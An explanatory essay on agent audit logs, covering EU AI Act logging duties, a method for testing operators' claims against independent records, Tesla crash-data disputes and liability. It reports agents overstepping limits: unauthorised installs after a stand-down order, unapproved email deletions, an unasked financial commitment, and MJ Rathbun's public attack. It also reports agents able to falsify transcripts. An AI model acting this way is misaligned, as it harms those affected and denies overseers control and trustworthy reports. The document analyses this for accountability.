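Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Some documents still give the old date, including Sharif's draft, published six weeks after the amendment.

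The Act will probably not cover most of the incidents that have made agents notorious, since sorting an inbox or editing Wikipedia is not a listed high-risk use. Where it does apply, Pustozerova and colleagues observe that it does not prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, and that six months of logs may not be enough to catch an attack that builds up slowly. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

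A separate duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Brömme gives the general deadline as 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. Companies may therefore have to explain incidents more than a year before they have to keep the logs needed to do so. The duty covers only incidents that cause certain kinds of harm, so a break-in that causes none of them need not be reported under it. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under different rules.

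Technical standards could supply the missing detail. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Sharif claims that his format meets both, but he describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for "AI system lifecycle processes" and prEN 18229-1 as one for transparency. A buyer should check the format against the final texts.

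The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not issued a standard for agent logs. Its draft AI 300-1, from July 2026, covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place for approval steps and other controls around a model. Its draft AI 200-2, from August, covers the evaluation of AI systems. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a NIST centre has also released a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, which could eventually help a log show whose authority an agent used.

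Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it. The current version of Sharif's draft expires on 19 February 2027. Rival formats include Stone's *AIVS* (2026) and *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), whose spring versions expired in September and November. Stone's format packages the log with a script for checking it. Because the company under investigation supplies that package, a careful auditor would use their own script.

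The AI Identity Management System draft of September 2026 has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. It deals mainly with how agents prove who they are and get permission to act, but it also requires tamper-evident audit records and specifies seven fields they must contain. Zhao points out that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing which database an agent had asked to delete.

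## Testing an operator's account against the records

Even a good log is useful for checking an operator's account only if the account includes a definite claim. "The agent acted on its own" is too vague, because the operator can reinterpret it after seeing the records. Similarly, an operator who said "I never told it what to write" can later claim to have meant only "I never mentioned Shambaugh by name" without seeming to change their story.

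Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out a method that would prevent this. Whoever makes or checks a claim has to fix four things before reaching any verdict:

1. the policy the agent was supposed to follow, and which version of it
2. the actions and the period the claim covers
3. the records needed to check it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

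Zhao adapts this from accountancy, where auditors look for suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of the four.

Zhao's main decision rule covers claims that every action of some kind followed a policy. One genuine action that broke the policy contradicts such a claim. If the breach is a missing item, such as an approval, it contradicts the claim only if the log that should contain the item is complete for the period. To support the claim, the evidence must show that the records include every relevant action and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise, the auditor gives a verdict of "undecidable" and names the missing record.

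### A month of emails

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao restates this as the checkable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires a grant, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues and records. The grant must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments.

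Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs the permissions it grants, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. The auditor's verdict depends on which of these records are available.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable, because settings do not record emails |
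| B | Email tx-19: the agent's log names a grant, the server recorded a user approving it for that recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later | This email met P-7, but the March claim needs the same match for every other delivery |
| C | Email tx-23: the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim |
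| D | Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes every integrity check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four, and the server has no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

The available records contain no grant for tx-23 or tx-31. The server's log was complete for tx-23, so that grant did not exist, but the grant for tx-31 may have been in the log the firm lost. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao's method extends, says more generally that one missing field can leave a policy undecidable, however many other events a log contains.

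### Why a click on "confirm" was not authorisation

Email tx-23 went to a press address after the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account. The agent's own interface wrote that entry, so it comes from the party under examination. It is evidence that the interface registered a click, but not that a person considered the recipient and attachment. P-7 also called for a grant rather than a click. The AI Identity Management System draft similarly states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" unless software binds them to a grant.

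This can seem harsh, because the user may have read the address carefully and wanted the email to go, in which case a person did approve it in the ordinary sense. But the firm chose P-7, and if only the agent recorded the approval, a faulty agent could have recorded it wrongly. Grants have limits too, since a person can approve one without understanding it.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory in which an agent mistook a remark for approval. The head of the lab sent the agent a thread about a software tool for discussion. When the agent began recommending the tool, he replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started installing in the same turn. It added 107 components that nobody had authorised. A log with only a yes-or-no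 field for approval might have recorded this as a yes. If the lab had required him to approve the exact command, the agent would have had to ask a separate question and wait for the answer.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that an operator cannot support a claim like the firm's with the agent's log alone. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In another, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log has to give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, which leaves "undecidable". The gateway's log distinguishes the two histories because it includes the third email if the agent sent it.

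The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent recorded an approval, or if the independent record omits the recipient, the records could look the same even if nobody had approved that email.

The proof assumes that the independent writers are accurate, and that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out but never invent them. The second assumption may not hold, since some of OpenAI's agents could falsify their transcripts. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real logs, so nobody knows how often two auditors using it would agree.

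*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that an independent record is needed. The researchers examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then altered 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the clean ones, and panels of three people caught 37% of the altered records. In a separate set of runs, comparing each record with a ledger kept outside the agent's software exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers had designed the alterations to be hard to see, so readers would probably catch more of a careless editor's changes. Still, an operator who invites people to read the log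 for themselves is offering less reassurance than it seems.

### Three moves as checkable claims

Zhao applies the method to claims such as "every external action is logged", not to the excuses and justifications operators give after an incident. The next table extends the method to three of those, and these extensions do not come from the paper.

| Move | Checkable version | Records and their writers | Verdict they could give | Out of reach |
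|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I did not instruct it" | From set-up until the act, no message, standing file or scheduled task from the operator asked for an act of this kind | Text of every model call (model providers); messages (harness or messaging service); persona file history (an outside version-control service) | Contradicted by one such order; supported if the providers' records cover every call; otherwise undecidable | What the operator hoped for; whether the act was foreseeable; how much blame a careless set-up deserves |
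| "I told it to stop" | The operator sent an order covering the act, and the order was in the model's input before the agent acted | Order and time sent (messaging service); receipt (harness); model input (provider); time of the act (the service the agent acted on) | Supported if the records match; contradicted if complete records have no such order or show that it arrived too late; otherwise undecidable | Why the model carried on; whether an order alone was a reasonable precaution |
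| "It was right on the merits" | At least 95 of 100 randomly chosen statements agree with their cited sources, and the agent had permission to post them | Published text and approvals (the website); sources (their publishers); findings on the sample (independent reviewers) | Supported or contradicted on each part, once reviewers have checked the sample and the list of approvals | Whether the work was worth having; whether good work excuses the agent's later conduct |

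"I did not instruct it" is a claim that something never happened, so an operator needs complete records to support it. A model provider's records can serve this purpose, because an order can only influence an agent if the harness passes it to the model. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched their outside ledger exactly. However, the provider can't tell who typed the text, and an operator who runs a model on their own computer has no provider.

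Zhao's rule about every action doesn't fit "I told it to stop", because that is a claim that something did happen. One genuine message is enough to show that the operator gave the order. To show that the agent ignored the order, the operator also needs records of when the message arrived and whether it was still in the model's input.

The Cincinnati lab had some of these records. Six hours before the installation, a second agent that reviewed the first one's work had told it to "stand down" on the same tool, because the head of the lab had decided against using it. The first agent acknowledged the message. The lab could therefore produce the order, the acknowledgement and the later commands, which are good evidence that the agent had received a contrary instruction. But the lab's software did not enforce that instruction. When the head of the lab noticed the installation and typed "Stop",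 the agent halted.

Records also have to be detailed enough to show what the agent did. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that, in the case of Summer Yue's inbox, a log could identify each unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated tool for deleting email. If it had used a general command line, a checker could flag an unapproved command but not the emails it deleted. The comment in one of the agent's commands suggests that it used a command line at least once.

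Outsiders can most easily test the claim that "it was right on the merits", because the agent's output is usually public. The errors an editor found in the Wikipedia agent's citations would contradict a claim that all of them were accurate. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample to test a weaker claim, such as that most were accurate. The operator and the critics would need to agree on the pass mark before the check, since either could otherwise choose one that suited the result. Zhao also warns that records cannot settle whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning. Standards such as "useful" or "important" would be difficult to turn into a rule at all.

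### The MJ Rathbun operator's statement

GitHub's record of MJ Rathbun's activity can show when the agent's account published the attack. But the operator's claims, which The Shamblog reproduces, are mostly about private messages and files that this record does not cover.

| What the operator claimed | Verdict on the public records | Missing record |
|---|---|---|
| Did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh | Undecidable | Messages and scheduled tasks up to publication |
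| Did not tell it what to say or how to respond (assuming the statement lost a "not") | Undecidable for the period before the attack | The same messages, and the original wording of the statement |
| Did not review the post before publication | Undecidable | Drafts and notifications sent to the operator, and a record of when the operator opened files on the machine |
| Said only "you should act more professional" after the backlash | Undecidable | Every message from the backlash until the shutdown |
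| Gave only short replies, with little supervision | Undecidable | The complete message history |
| Did not know when two hostile lines entered the persona file | Not checkable, because it concerns the operator's knowledge; "the operator wrote neither line" is checkable but undecidable | The file's edit history, with the author of each change |
| Switched between several providers' models | Undecidable, though easy to check | Usage records from each provider |

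The second claim shows why the period and the policy matter. By the operator's own account, the agent was told "You should act more professional", which is an instruction about how to respond, so the claim is false if it covers the whole time the agent ran. If it covers only the time before the attack, its truth depends on whether "Push back when necessary" in the persona file counts as telling the agent how to respond. The statement doesn't define "instruction", so an operator and a critic could argue about this indefinitely.

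The agent's own account may also conflict with the operator's fourth claim. In a GitHub comment that The Shamblog reproduces, the agent wrote that after the incident its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The operator quoted a different sentence and added, "That was it." Both accounts could be true if the operator gave the guidance the agent described on another occasion. The agent's comment is too confused to refute the operator's account, but it is a good reason to want the full set of messages.

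It is not even entirely certain who wrote the statement. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to be the agent's operator to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author could publish there, but the agent could too. Shambaugh nevertheless accepted that a human wrote it.

"Undecidable" means that the records don't settle the question, though one side may still be more likely to be right. Shambaugh was judging plausibility, so his 75% estimate that the agent acted without orders is consistent with these verdicts. A reader can reasonably believe the operator's account of the attack but should not call it confirmed.

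### Selective release of logs

Operators usually decide which records outsiders see, and they can mislead people without altering any of them. Carmakers have faced disputes over this for longer than operators of AI agents have, and Tesla's disputes are well documented.

In March 2018 a driver died in a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, let Tesla take part in its inquiry on condition that the company did not release investigative information. In its letter removing Tesla, the NTSB (2018) complained that the company's press statement was "incomplete" and speculated about the cause. It also mentioned an earlier breach, when Tesla published crash data. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla blamed the driver and said it had withdrawn from the agreement, which left it free to publish more.

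A company can also fail to produce a record that would help the other side. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* recounts a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a recording of what its cameras had detected. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. They hired a hacker, who found the data on a chip from the car, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

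Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. The judge at first found too little evidence that the failure was intentional, but Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data. Tesla has continued to release only partial data. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but other details were redacted.

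Zhao's method deals with part of this problem. An operator who releases three harmless messages has not supported the claim that there were no harmful ones, because someone chose which messages to release. Naming the required records in advance also makes any gap obvious. But a guilty operator may welcome a finding of "undecidable" and can get it by withholding or deleting a log. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened.

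*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) suggests that missing, selective or self-serving logs can justify an adverse inference by a court, which means assuming that the missing material would have hurt whoever controlled the logging. This seems fair when someone destroys records after a person they may have harmed has asked for them. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the machine after Shambaugh had asked for the persona file's history. An adverse inference would be unfair to someone whose model provider erased its copies on a normal schedule, so a court should ask who caused the gap and what they knew at the time.

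### Hobbyists who keep no logs

A rule that depends on good records can work for many hobbyists who run an agent on a home computer, because OpenClaw saves session transcripts and daily logs by default. However, the owner can edit or delete them.

The Cincinnati lab had only about a dozen members, but Cuadros and Maiga matched each important statement in their paper to a shell log, message or file comparison. They also recorded that the agent first described the episode as a technical failure and only later, in a structured interview, as a policy violation. The paper discloses that Cuadros ran the system, took part in the incident and analysed it afterwards. The lab also kept the logs, so outsiders still have to trust the lab that the logs are complete.

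Investigators may be unable to get an anonymous operator's records because nobody knows whom to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an investigator put distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the model provider to search its logs for that text within a narrow period. A match links the agent to a customer account. Rathbun's agent read replies on GitHub, so somebody could have tried this during the six days it kept running after the attack, with help from whichever provider the operator was using at the time. The method doesn't work for a model on the operator's own computer, and it has to be used while the agent is still running.

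### When the facts are clear but the blame is not

Both sides in the Key Largo trial relied on the recovered data, which showed that the car had detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. Tesla's lawyer argued that the driver, who had bent down to pick up his phone, would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at 62 miles an hour, a speed at which it would have covered 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. That is very little time, but an attentive driver might have seen the parked vehicle well before the car detected the pedestrian. The data established what the car had detected, but the jurors still had to decide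 what the driver and the car should have done. They found Tesla 33% at fault.

Agent logs will leave the same kind of dispute unresolved. Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A complete log could show that he asked only for access to the event and never saw the price. It wouldn't settle how to divide the loss between him and the company that let the agent make financial commitments without asking.

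To narrow such disputes, Yao would have courts ask four questions that a log can answer:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harm?
3. Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as harming an outsider, without confirmation?

For Rathbun, the operator's statement suggests that the answer to the first, third and fourth questions is yes. The second is harder, and even the agent's private transcript might not be enough to answer it. The agent may have attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted, which would make the attack a bad means to the operator's goal, or it may have been pursuing a new goal, such as defending its reputation.

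The answer would change the legal argument in Yao's framework. If the attack was a means to the operator's goal, the operator's liability would depend largely on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the attack. If the agent had substituted its own goal, Yao would generally release the operator from liability for the agent's conduct and hold the developer strictly liable. But Yao's discussion of the Rathbun case also makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Under that test, "you respond, dont ask me" could count heavily against the operator, even if complete records showed they never ordered the attack.
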